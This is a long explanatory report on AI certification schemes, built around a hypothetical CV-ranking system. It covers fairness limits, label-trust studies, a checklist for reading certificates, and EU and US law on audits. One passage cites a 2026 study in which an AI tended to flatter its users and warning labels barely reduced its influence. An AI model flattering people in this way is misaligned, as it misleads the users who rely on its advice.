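The limits should cover differences between groups as well as the overall amount of change. Suppose the fixed set contains CVs from 700 men and 300 women, and the ranker originally selects 140 men and 60 women, which is 20% of each. An update replaces only ten of the 200 selected applicants, but eight of the ten who drop out are women and eight of their replacements are men. The ranker now selects 146 men and 54 women, and the ratio of women's selection rate to men's has fallen from 1.00 to 0.86. With so few people changing places, this could be chance, so it justifies a full retest but not suspension.

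The platform should also get a contract that requires the model's supplier to give notice of updates and keep the old version available during the retest. If the supplier refuses, the platform can run the fixed test set every day and stop using the model when the results move outside the limits. It could also switch to a model whose weights it can download, so nobody else can change it. If the old version disappears before the new one has passed, the certifier should suspend the certificate, even though the platform is not to blame.

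### Two ways for a scheme to fail

Cihon and colleagues distinguish two failures of certification. In symbol-substance decoupling, a platform doesn't do what its certificate says it does, such as sending notices. In means-ends decoupling, the platform meets every criterion but the scheme misses its goal, as when a fully documented ranking system is still unfair.

Someone has to check certified systems against the scheme's own criteria, preferably without warning, to detect whether a certificate no longer reflects actual practice (symbol-substance decoupling). Signs of this can include mismatches between the scoring log and the delivery log, different scores from the live and tested versions, and staff who have never heard of the certified procedure. Cihon and colleagues recommend continuous assessment by qualified assessors who gather their own evidence.

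Means-ends decoupling does not show up in such checks, because the system passes them. The scheme owner has to measure the outcome it wanted, such as how many applicants found and corrected an error, or whether older women got more interviews. Cihon and colleagues describe three causes:

- The criteria are too uniform. A rule that every system must use a particular diverse dataset becomes a handicap when a better one appears.
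- Solving one problem makes another worse. The platform might equalise the rates for men and women by selecting more young women, and leave older women worse off.
- The criteria are so rigid that they rule out better solutions.

To reduce rigidity, they propose relying less on fixed rules and more on changing the applicant's culture. This conflicts with the need for criteria that two assessors would judge the same way. A scheme could instead let the platform propose another way of meeting a criterion, provided the alternative measures the same outcome.

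The two failures can look alike from outside because certified systems do badly in both cases. Suppose a scheme has certified 40 rankers, and they often select older women at too low a rate. A re-check finds that 30 meet the criteria and ten do not. If older women do much better on the 30 than on the ten, the criteria probably help and the certifier's checks are at fault. If they do equally badly on both, stricter checks will not help, and the scheme owner needs new criteria.

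### How people read AI labels

An early study, *Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, 2023), combined 12 interviews with a survey of 302 people. It found that labels could communicate trustworthiness and ease worries about data, though worries about performance were harder to address. More recent experiments have found effects of different sizes, and some have found no effect.

*Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest effects, from three experiments with an invented system much like the CV ranker. Participants imagined applying for a job at a company that used an AI called MyJob to decide whom to interview. In the first experiment, with 128 people, a simple label raised trust in the system's competence by 0.95 points on a seven-point scale and willingness to use it by 1.10 points. In the third, with 846 people recruited to resemble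 the UK population, average trust in competence was 5.06 with a label and 4.27 without, and average willingness to use the system was 4.04 with a label and 3.40 without. The label had about the same effect for a music recommender as for a hiring system, although people thought the hiring decision mattered more.

The second experiment, with 232 people, added a longer label that listed seven principles of trustworthy AI. The longer label raised trust in competence by a further 0.55 points over the simple label, although it contained no test results. In the third experiment, people rated an unlabelled system's competence at 3.92 if they had seen a labelled one and 4.21 if they had not. A small supplier that cannot afford certification may therefore lose trust even if its system is just as good.

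*Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) found that a certificate had almost no effect on people's trust in an AI adviser or on how much they let it invest. The researchers asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and deciding how much to entrust to the adviser. Only some were given an adviser with a certificate from TÜV, a well-known German certifier. Average trust was 3.06 out of 5 with the certificate and 3.16 without it. On average, people entrusted €54,454 to the certified adviser and €51,673 to the uncertified one, a difference that chance could easily explain.

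The wording may partly explain the disagreement. De Almeida and colleagues told participants that a panel of experts had verified the system against set criteria. Tausch and colleagues told theirs that the certificate did not ensure that the adviser worked correctly. The studies also differed in country and task, so this is only a plausible explanation, but it suggests that stating a label's limits can stop it from inflating trust. Stating them would also make the label less attractive to suppliers who want it for marketing.

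A label's effect also depends on whether people trust the label or its issuer. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally did not change trust in an AI system, but that trust rose among people who trusted the issuer. *Enhancing Perceived Fairness of AI-Based Personnel Selection Procedures*, an experiment with 180 people on AI job interviews, found that applicants' views of fairness depended on whether they trusted the label.

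People probably infer more from a certificate than the certifier assessed. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*, the label "trustworthy AI" made people more likely to believe that car AI cares about their well-being, but no more likely to believe that it is competent. Tausch and colleagues cite a 1999 study in which shoppers took a seal for business and security practices as a sign of better products. *Public attitudes towards AI assurance*, UK research by Thinks Strategy and Insight, found that knowing a product was certified was enough for most participants.

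Experience with a system can correct a false impression of it, though jobseekers rarely get the chance to learn this way. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, another vendor's summary, describes an experiment in which 644 people used an AI to identify bacterial infestations. Before using it, people trusted a certified system more than an uncertified one (3.53 against 3.19) and were slightly less vigilant. Afterwards, the system's reliability mattered most, and an unreliable system disappointed people more if it had a certificate. But certification also helped people follow the unreliable system's advice when it was correct.

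Adding a warning to a label may do little to reduce an AI system's influence on people. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people used an AI that tended to flatter them. Explicit warnings about the flattery lowered trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations but had little effect on how much the AI's advice influenced them.

Most of these studies tested members of the public with invented systems, but a professional buyer can ask for more than a label. Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Communication Gap*, interviewed 16 people, most of whom worked with AI, about labels modelled on those for energy efficiency. The interviewees liked the simplicity, and one called the label "very consumer-friendly, if what it says is true". But some misunderstood the contents, and they disagreed about whether suppliers should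 certify themselves.

### A procedure for reading a certificate

An employer can check most certificates in under an hour by going through nine points:

1. **Object and version.** Find out whether the certificate covers a person, an organisation or a system. For a system, compare the version and use with your own.
2. **Criteria.** Get the full text, including any pass marks. A title such as "responsible AI" is not a criterion.
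3. **Exclusions.** Look for missing groups, languages, types of job and outside models.
4. **Tests and access.** Ask what the certifier ran itself, on which data, and what the supplier refused to show.
5. **Who paid.** Ask who chose the certifier and whether it also advised the supplier.
6. **Date.** Check when the tests took place as well as when the certificate expires.
7. **Open findings.** Ask for any faults that the certifier allowed the supplier to fix later, with the deadlines.
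8. **Register entry.** Look up the certificate on the issuer's own site, because a seal in a brochure survives a suspension.
9. **Complaint route.** Find out who handles complaints and whether people affected by the system can use it.

The register matters because people are bad at recognising genuine marks. In Amtivo's *Britain’s £5 Billion Trust Problem*, a survey of 1,560 UK adults, 31.9% thought they recognised at least one of three marks the company had invented. Amtivo sells certification, so it has an interest in the result.

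The certificate that AENOR issued to Red.es, the Spanish public body, is a useful real example because it fits on one page:

| Point | What the certificate shows | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Object and version | An organisation at one address in Madrid, with no named system | Which AI systems does Red.es use? |
| Criteria | AENOR's private specification EP 40201:2025 | What exactly did Red.es commit to? |
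| Exclusions | None; it covers commitments for "any" AI system within the body's remit | Do the commitments apply to systems bought from others? |
| Tests and access | None listed | Did AENOR examine any individual system? |
| Who paid | Not stated | What was the fee, and did AENOR give any advice? |
| Date | 23 December 2025 to 23 December 2028 | Are there checks in between? |
| Open findings | None listed | Is there a report? |
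| Register entry | Number IAR-2025/0001 | Does AENOR confirm that it is still valid? |
| Complaint route | AENOR's telephone number and website, but no procedure | Who handles a complaint about a Red.es system? |

The criteria are the part of a certificate to read most closely. According to AENOR's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Certification*, the scheme can serve as a step towards ISO/IEC 42001 and combines mandatory commitments with voluntary ones that each organisation can define for itself. Two holders of the same certificate may therefore have promised different things. In a press release, AENOR (2026) lists the subjects of Red.es's commitments, which include an AI policy, security and privacy, human oversight and lower greenhouse gas emissions. It adds that Red.es must keep its commitments public, so a reader should be able to get the full text.

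The press release also goes further than the certificate. It describes the award as evidence of a safe, transparent and ethical model of digitalisation, and an AENOR director calls it a message of "máxima confianza" (maximum trust) to the public. The certificate shows only that, in December 2025, AENOR judged that Red.es met AENOR's own specification for organisations committed to using AI responsibly. Someone refused a grant by a Red.es system would still need to know which system it was, which commitments apply to it and whether anyone has tested it.

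## What the law makes of a private certificate

A private certificate for the CV ranker currently gives the platform very little help in court or with a regulator. Several recent laws deal with outside assessment of AI, but they give legal weight to particular standards, procedures or assessors. A private certificate does not qualify just because it covers the same subject.

### Four degrees of legal effect

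Suppose a jobseeker sues the platform and the platform produces its certificate. Depending on the law, the certificate could have one of four effects:

1. No effect. No statute gives the certificate any weight, although a contract can. An employer might require the platform to stay certified and claim damages if it does not.
2. Evidence. The court may weigh the certificate, or the audit behind it, with everything else.
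3. Presumption of compliance. The court assumes that the platform did what the law required, and the jobseeker has to show otherwise.
4. Condition of sale or use. The platform may not sell the ranker, or employers may not use it, without the assessment.

Even if a certificate has no legal effect, its holder or issuer can break advertising law by making false claims about it. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that TRUSTe, a website certifier, had in more than 1,000 cases skipped the yearly recertification it promised. TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle.

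| Law or commitment | Effect of an assessment | What the CV ranker's certificate earns |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Presumption for suppliers that apply certain standards; condition of sale for some systems | Nothing directly, but the platform can reuse the test results |
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 42 | Evidence, if the authorities have approved the criteria | Nothing, unless it is an approved certificate |
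| California's rules on bias in hiring | Evidence | The fairness test counts |
| New York City's hiring-audit law | Condition of use | The fairness test may count, if it follows the city's format |
| California SB 813 | Evidence, if the audit followed a recognised standard | Possibly something, once such standards exist |
| California AB 1405 | None; it regulates auditors | Nothing, and the certifier may have to register |
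| Illinois SB 315 | Compulsory audit, but no duty to pass before release | Nothing |
| Virginia HB 797 | None; it orders a study | Nothing |
| White House accord | None | Nothing |
| US health-software programme | Condition of full federal payment for hospitals | Nothing |

### The CE marking and the private seal

The EU AI Act classifies software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. A supplier can sometimes avoid this classification by showing that its system poses no significant risk, but not if the system profiles people, which includes scoring applicants from their CVs. The platform will therefore have to meet requirements on risk management, training data, documentation, record-keeping, information for employers, human oversight, accuracy and security.

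The procedure for showing that a system meets these requirements is called conformity assessment. For hiring software, the supplier carries it out alone:

1. The platform checks its quality-management system against the Act.
2. It examines its own technical documentation to decide whether the ranker meets each requirement.
3. It checks that the way it developed the ranker, and its plan for monitoring the ranker after sale, match the documentation.
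4. It signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking and registers the ranker in an EU database.

Some other systems must have an outside assessor called a notified body, which an EU country has designated and reported to the European Commission. The Act requires one for certain biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, unless the supplier has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards. AI in a medical device goes through the medical device procedure, which often involves a notified body too. In these cases, the supplier needs the body's certificate to sell the system.

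Harmonised standards are European standards that the Commission has requested and then listed in the EU's Official Journal. A supplier that applies one is presumed to conform with the requirements it covers. The supplier does not need a certificate to get this presumption, though an outside audit could help prove that it applied the standard. ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI, is not a harmonised standard under the Act, so a certificate for it creates no presumption.

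A private seal cannot replace the CE marking, however strict the private scheme is. EU law reserves the CE marking for showing conformity with EU requirements and forbids other marks that could mislead people about its meaning. A supplier may display a private seal next to the CE marking if the seal does not obscure it or confuse its meaning.

The law would require the CV ranker to carry a CE marking, but the marking would rest on the platform's own assessment. It would not show an employer that anyone outside the platform had examined the ranker. The private seal would be optional, but an independent certifier might have tested the rankings before issuing it.

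The EU's "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to its digital laws, postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties from 2 August 2026, the date given in older guides. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for hiring software and the other uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. One reason for the delay was that the harmonised standards were not ready. A 2026 certificate that describes the ranker as "AI Act compliant" therefore refers to duties that do not yet apply, and the certifier probably had no final standards to test against.

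The platform will also need a new conformity assessment whenever it substantially modifies the ranker. Changes it planned and assessed in advance do not count as substantial. A platform that retrains every few months should therefore describe the retraining, and the limits on what retraining may change, in its original documentation. It could model this on the certifier's rules for material changes, such as the requirement to rerun a fixed set of CVs after each update.

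### Data protection certificates

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has had its own certification system since 2018. Under Article 42, a company can get a certificate for a particular way of processing personal data, such as scoring applicants. Either a data protection authority or an accredited private body can issue the certificate, using criteria the authorities have approved. The certificate lasts up to three years, and the company must give the certifier access to the processing.

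An approved certificate has a modest legal effect. The company can use it as part of its evidence that it complies, and an authority must take it into account when deciding whether to impose a fine and how large the fine should be. It does not reduce the company's responsibilities or the authority's powers. It therefore has more legal weight than a purely private seal, but it does not create a presumption of compliance.

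A certificate approved under Article 42 of the GDPR could be most useful to the platform as a sales tool. An employer that hires another company to process applicants' data must choose one that offers sufficient guarantees of data protection, and an approved certificate helps to show that it did. In 2022 the European data protection authorities approved Europrivacy as the first data protection seal valid across the EU. A general transparency certificate with a chapter on privacy does not count as an Article 42 certificate unless its criteria have that approval, so an employer should ask which authority approved them.

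### Rules for hiring in California and New York City

In the United States, the fairness test behind the CV ranker's certificate may matter more in law than the certificate itself. Under California's civil-rights regulations on automated hiring, in force since October 2025, whether a system was tested for bias is relevant to both a discrimination claim and the defence. A court can consider how good, recent and broad the testing was, what it found and how the employer responded. A certificate that records only a pass would contain almost none of this, so the platform should keep the full report.

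New York City goes further by barring employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the audit. The auditor must calculate selection or scoring rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, in the city's format. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, so an employer might argue that it doesn't apply because its recruiters still make their own decisions.

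The city sets no pass mark, so an employer could publish the selection ratio of 0.75 from the earlier fairness test and keep using the ranker without breaking this law. A rejected applicant could then cite the same figure in a discrimination case.

### California's two laws on AI auditors

On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors. SB 813 is about independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are auditors that a state agency has designated as expert in assessing AI risks. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. Neither law requires any company to have an audit, although *StateScoop*'s report of the signing, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026), refers to "new audit requirements".

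The first law gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for becoming an IVO and procedures for suspending or removing one (GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026, has the enacted text, but the summary above it describes an older version). The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess AI risks, has enough technical staff, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from the assessed company's control. It must also set up working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

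An IVO may charge the assessed company a reasonable market rate, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. The company therefore can't agree to pay only if it passes, but it still chooses the IVO, so the main conflict of interest remains.

Each IVO must report yearly to the agency and the Legislature on its methods and on relevant changes in its governance or funding. It may redact trade secrets and information that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can. It must keep the unredacted information for five years. The report does not have to include audit results, so an employer could read all of it without learning which systems had failed.

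The law's effect in court comes from a single sentence. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an auditor followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The sentence refers to audits, not certificates, and does not require the auditor to be an IVO. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year before the agency's deadline, so at first there may be no identified standard for an auditor to follow.

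The sentence can also help either side. Suppose the platform's audit followed a recognised standard but left unresolved a finding that older women reached the shortlist half as often as older men. The platform could cite the audit to show that it took care, and a rejected applicant could argue that the platform knew about the problem and kept selling the ranker.

The second law is stricter with auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 1 January 2029 nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. A covered audit is one that examines the controls, processes or systems a company needs in order to comply with state law. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an advocacy group's comparison, describes the registration requirement as applying to any AI audit, which is too broad.

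Whether the CV ranker's certifier must register depends on what it examines. It does not need to register for checking only whether notices reach applicants within seven days, if no California law sets that deadline. It probably does need to register if it assesses the controls the platform uses to comply with California's discrimination law. Many certifiers will do both in one visit, so those with Californian customers would be wise to register.

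A registered auditor has to give the client a signed report with the audit's scope, results and supporting evidence. The report must also describe the audit's limits, including anything in scope that the auditor did not assess and any important gaps in access. This is more than many certificates contain, but the law does not require the client to publish the report, so an employer should ask for it before signing a contract.

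AB 1405 also has rules on independence:

- An auditor may not evaluate a system or control that it materially designed or operated for the client.
- It may not assign someone who, in the past 12 months, worked for the client in a job with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
- People may not seek or accept a job with the client while they are taking part in the audit.
- The auditor may accept reasonable payment for the audit.

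An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit. Under the final text, they can open negotiations with the platform the day after they finish. Accountants and accounting firms count as meeting the reporting and independence rules if they follow their profession's standards.

The state can remove a registered auditor who breaks the law, after giving notice and a chance to fix the violation, and can refer the case to the Attorney General. The enforcement provisions set no specific penalty for selling covered audits without registering, though California's general law against unlawful business practices probably covers this. The state must say on the register that registration is not an endorsement.

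Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that both laws are a first step in building the infrastructure for future audit requirements. AB 1018, a bill awaiting a Senate vote in July 2026, would require outside audits of systems that make or assist "consequential decisions" about people. A law like that could require an audit of a ranker like this one, and the state would already have a list of auditors to use.

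### How SB 813 lost its liability shield

SB 813 began as a much stronger law for certified companies. Its effect shrank in stages:

| Version | Who would oversee the verifiers | Effect in court |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | The Attorney General | A complete defence, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | The Attorney General | A presumption that the developer took reasonable care |
| January 2026 | A new state commission | None |
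| July 2026 | A new commission that also writes standards | Relevant but not conclusive |
| Late August 2026 | The Government Operations Agency | Relevant but not conclusive |

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the first stage. Private bodies, then called multistakeholder regulatory organisations, would have certified AI models and applications. If a system injured someone or damaged property, the developer could have defeated the claim by showing that the system was certified at the time, even if the claimant had good evidence that the developer had been careless.

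The committee's analysis objected that immunity weakens the incentive to take care and leaves victims to bear losses they did not cause. It also found the checks on certifiers weak, because they would have audited their own independence and the Attorney General could not have changed their plans. The bill's sponsor, an organisation called Fathom, hoped to become a certifier. Business groups and consumer lawyers both opposed the bill.

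The lenient certifier in the earlier example issued 81 certificates, 24 of them to unsound systems. Under the March 2025 text, each of those 24 certificates could have blocked the claims of everyone the system injured. The Attorney General could have removed the certifier after a serious accident, but that would not have helped those already injured, because the defence depended on the certificate's status when the injury happened. Such a defence would also have made lenient certifiers more attractive to careless developers. It would probably have done little for the platform against Ms Jones, since an unfair ranking is neither a personal injury nor damage to property.

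In May 2025 the bill's complete defence became a rebuttable presumption, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). A court would have assumed that the developer had taken reasonable care until the injured person produced admissible evidence that the court found contradicted this. The bill stalled in that committee later that month.

When SB 813 returned in January 2026, it no longer contained the presumption that had shielded developers, as the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. A new AI Standards and Safety Commission would have designated the certifiers, renamed IVOs in this version. The technology trade group TechNet complained that the bill now lacked "clear incentives", according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). The complaint has some merit, because a developer gains less from an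 audit that gives it no protection. But the earlier versions created that incentive at the expense of people whom certified systems had harmed.

By summer the commission was to write two levels of standards, a minimum for legal compliance and an advanced level for systems that go well beyond it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) records the amendment that made audits relevant but not conclusive. It also quotes the California Chamber of Commerce's objection that seven commissioners could not have the expertise to judge AI in fields from healthcare to transport. The Chamber added that the bill was unclear about whether the standards would be advisory or binding.

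Legislators removed the commission from the bill in late August, apparently in the amendments that LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) dates to 24 August. Both houses approved the final text on 30 August. The agency that took over the work has to set criteria for the verifiers, but it no longer has to write standards for AI systems. California will therefore have a way to recognise expert auditors but no official standard of its own for what makes a system safe or transparent.

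### Illinois, Virginia and the White House

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) in July 2026. From 2028, developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than 10^26 calculations must hire an outside auditor every year.

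The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience working with technical experts in the safety of such models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The developer must provide all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes, but it can require the auditor to work on its premises, restrict note-taking and forbid copies. These conditions closely resemble the locked room in which a certifier might inspect the CV ranker's weights.

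The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The report must include a finding on whether the developer has substantially complied and an explanation of any material deviations. The audit is compulsory, but nothing in the audit provisions makes the release of a model depend on a favourable report. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the penalties for violating the Act at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the Attorney General can enforce them.

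The auditor checks mainly whether the developer has written, published and followed its own plan for managing catastrophic risks. The Act lists the subjects the plan must cover but leaves the developer to set the thresholds for dangerous abilities. A developer could therefore get a good report for following a weak plan.

The CV ranker's platform is far too small for this law to cover. Even if it builds the ranker on a large developer's model, that developer's audit will not help an employer much. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It does not cover unfair treatment of job applicants.

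Virginia has only ordered a study of IVOs, so nobody can yet truthfully claim to be licensed there as one. As introduced, HB 797 would have had a state technology agency license IVOs, according to VPAP's *HB797* (2026). The version that became law in April 2026 instead requires a legislative commission on technology to examine whether the state should have a framework for IVOs and, if it recommends one, to consider licensing. A companion act with similar wording, the Virginia General Assembly's *CHAPTER 426*, made the report due by 1 November 2026. The Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027 if the process works as intended.

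There is no federal licence either. The accord that leading AI companies signed with the White House on 29 September 2026 is a commitment, not a statute, so it gives certificates no standing in court. The FTC might treat a company's public promise of an outside assessment as deceptive if no assessment took place. But the accord does not define a qualified assessor, so it would be hard to show that a weak assessment broke the promise. A company could make its commitment more credible by choosing an auditor that meets Illinois's requirements, or an IVO once California has designated some.

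A draft federal bill would fill this gap. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the California Assembly committee's analysis, a federal centre would license IVOs and could suspend them or revoke their licences. Large developers would have to hire an IVO twice a year and give it unredacted records and access to staff. The centre could refer problems to the Attorney General.

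### Certified health software

In the US, private bodies already certify electronic health record software against federal rules on algorithmic transparency. The federal health-technology office, ONC, writes the criteria and authorises private laboratories to test products and private certifiers to approve them. The certifiers also check products after approval, and ONC publishes a list of all certified products.

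Developers can lawfully sell uncertified records software, but hospitals and doctors generally need a certified product to avoid cuts in their payments from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. Few hospitals would buy a system that reduced their income, so the certificate works almost like a condition of sale.

Since January 2025, the criteria have included one on software that helps clinicians make decisions. If a records system comes with a predictive model, such as one that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, users must be able to see 31 details about it. These include the model's purpose, the uses its developer warns against, the data used to develop it, how the developer checked it for fairness, and how well it performs. The developer must also manage the model's risks and publish a summary of how it does so.

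A certifier checks that this information is present, but not that the model is accurate or fair. For some items, including the results of testing on outside data, the software may list the information as unavailable. A hospital could therefore buy a certified product containing a model that nobody outside the developer had tested. The hospital could at least see that the test results were missing, unlike an employer who has only the CV ranker's scores.

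The programme gives private certifiers influence, but the government sets the criteria they certify against and can change them. In December 2025 the office proposed to remove the requirement for this information about models, as part of a plan to cut or revise more than half of its certification criteria and reduce the burden on developers. The proposal changes nothing unless a final rule takes effect. Before treating a certificate as a sign of transparency, a hospital should look up the current criterion and check which version the product met. If the requirement has been removed, the hospital can still write the 31 items into its contract with the supplier.

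## Whether certification can replace public regulation and audit

In the US health-software programme, private certifiers check products against criteria that the government wrote. Some people would give private bodies much more of the work, including choosing the methods or even setting the rules. Others think private assessment mostly protects the companies that pay for it.

### Four positions

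The boldest claim for certification is that it can do what the law does, but faster. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act's duties for hiring software begin in December 2027. A platform that updates its CV ranker every four months would release about twenty versions in that time. The owner of a private certification scheme could revise its criteria between versions.

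Few people openly argue that certificates should replace the law altogether. Dean Ball, a US policy analyst, came fairly close in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Ball proposed that private bodies authorised by the government certify AI developers that volunteer. In return, the developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. The first version of California's SB 813 offered a similar exchange.

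Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, want competition between private regulators but would keep the goals public. Their proposal, in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), works roughly like this:

1. The government decides what result it wants, such as a maximum rate of serious errors.
2. It licenses private regulators that can achieve that result.
3. Companies must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but they can choose which one.
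4. The private regulators compete to find better or cheaper methods.
5. The government oversees them and can take away a licence.

For the CV ranker, the government might require that women's selection rate be at least 80% of men's in every type of job. One private regulator might test each new version, and another might monitor live scores. Unlike certification, this oversight would be mandatory for the platform.

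Platforms may choose the most lenient private regulator. The government can limit this risk by measuring results itself in a sample of systems. If 30% of the systems under one regulator miss the target, checking ten at random will find at least one of them 97% of the time. But some results are hard to measure, such as whether applicants are treated with respect. In those cases, competition would probably reward leniency, as it did among the pollution auditors in Gujarat.

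Papakonstantinou and colleagues, writing for the Digital Trust Council in July 2026, describe certification as "not a replacement for regulation". In their plan, the law sets a minimum, technical standards define it in detail, and certificates reward companies that exceed it. They compared ten existing instruments, including the AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001 and IEEE CertifAIEd, and found that none requires evidence that a system benefits the people it affects.

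Their certificate would therefore have tiers. The lowest would rely on evidence that many companies already have, such as test results and incident records. Higher tiers would require increasingly strong evidence of good outcomes in actual use. LEED, a label for green buildings, has four levels on a similar principle, and a building can earn one without a perfect score on every criterion.

A good outcome for the CV ranker is hard to define. Employers might fill vacancies in 20 days instead of 30, but that does little for applicants. If Ms Jones gets a job, somebody else doesn't, so applicants as a group gain only if the ranker matches people to jobs better. The platform could test this by using the ranker for a random half of vacancies and comparing how many recruits stay for a year, but by the time it had the answer, it would have replaced the version it tested. Papakonstantinou and colleagues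 want the affected communities to help define benefit, which would at least stop the platform from counting only what employers gain.

The most hostile view is that outside assessment mainly shields companies. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises the independence rules of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that assess AI systems. The rules cover evaluators' employment but, according to Bak-Coleman, miss recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. They also cannot remove an evaluator's fear of losing future access if it writes a harsh report. Bak-Coleman concludes that the rules make captured evaluations look independent.

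These loopholes could let a biased evaluation pass as independent, though they don't show that one has. But an evaluator's fear of losing access is much like a certifier's fear of losing a renewal. If the critics are right, a certificate can be worse than none, because the company can cite it to answer anyone who asks for stricter rules.

### What would have to be true

Certificates could replace the law only if buyers rewarded certified systems, and if bad systems either were refused a certificate or lost business for not having one. The people a system could harm would also have to be the people who choose it, and certifiers would have to be able to get the evidence they need.

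Buyers sometimes reward certified products. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point to SOC 2, the accountants' report on data security, which spread because corporate customers began to demand it from suppliers, though no law required it. But SOC 2 protects the customer's own data, and an employer has less reason to pay for fair treatment of applicants it will never meet. Papakonstantinou and colleagues accept that many buyers decide on price, convenience, speed or brand. They therefore want procurement rules, insurers and regulators to take certificates into account, so their plan depends partly on public authorities to create demand.

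There is also little evidence that bad systems reliably fail. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) studied the audits that New York City requires of hiring tools. One auditor stated whether tools had "passed" its standards, and the researchers found no published audit in which a tool had failed them. Tools may have failed in unpublished audits, but buyers would see only the passes. A supplier without a certificate is at little disadvantage when its competitors don't have one either, and Adigital has certified only a handful of systems.

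The CV ranker fails the test of whether those harmed are those who choose, because employers choose it and jobseekers bear its mistakes. Suppose telling every applicant the main factors in their score would cost the platform €40,000 a year. The notices would be worth €100,000 to applicants, but employers would pay only €10,000 for them, because they lower employers' legal risk. Sending the notices would be worthwhile overall, but the platform would lose €30,000 a year. Employers can learn from an honest certificate which ranker sends notices, but that doesn't make them willing to pay more, whereas a law can require the notices.

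For some AI products, a certificate could do much of what regulation would do, because the buyer suffers most of the harm when the product fails. One example is a tool that a company buys to search its own files.

A certifier can refuse to issue a certificate, but it cannot force anyone to hand over evidence, and a platform that expects to fail can choose not to apply. Even a legal duty to have an audit may not give the auditor access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that New York City's rules leave the auditor to determine how to get access to the tool and what evidence to collect. The duty also falls on employers, while the vendors that built the tools usually hold the code and training data.

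### Hiring audits in New York City

New York City's law is the closest thing to a trial of private assessment for products like the CV ranker. It has required yearly audits since July 2023 but sets no pass mark.

That autumn, 155 students looked for audits and notices to applicants on the websites of 391 employers. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that they spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, about as long as a determined jobseeker might. They found 18 audits and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with vacancies in the city, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice.

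The other employers may not have broken the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have decided that the law did not cover theirs. It applies only if the tool's score counts for more than any other factor, replaces the other factors or overrules them, so two employers could use the same ranker and have different duties. The researchers wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. The researchers call this situation "null compliance", because outsiders cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation. Most of the employers in the sample hire Cornell University graduates, so the results may not hold for warehouse jobs.

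The law was partly meant to help jobseekers avoid unfair tools, but the students often could not find the documents, even after clicking through 17 to 19 pages on average. None of the audits they found explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply. Since trained students with half an hour per employer could not make an informed choice, a jobseeker applying for twenty jobs probably could not either.

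Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer and had found 116 audits in 44 reports by November 2024. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one. In 53% of the audits, at least one group's selection or scoring rate was below four-fifths of the comparison group's. By contrast, *Null Compliance* found only nine of 386 ratios below that threshold.

The two results are closer than they look, because the reports in the earlier study averaged about 30 ratios each. If each ratio independently had a 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, about half of such reports would contain at least one low ratio. An employer reading an audit should therefore look at which groups have low ratios and how many people those ratios are based on, not just at whether any ratio is low.

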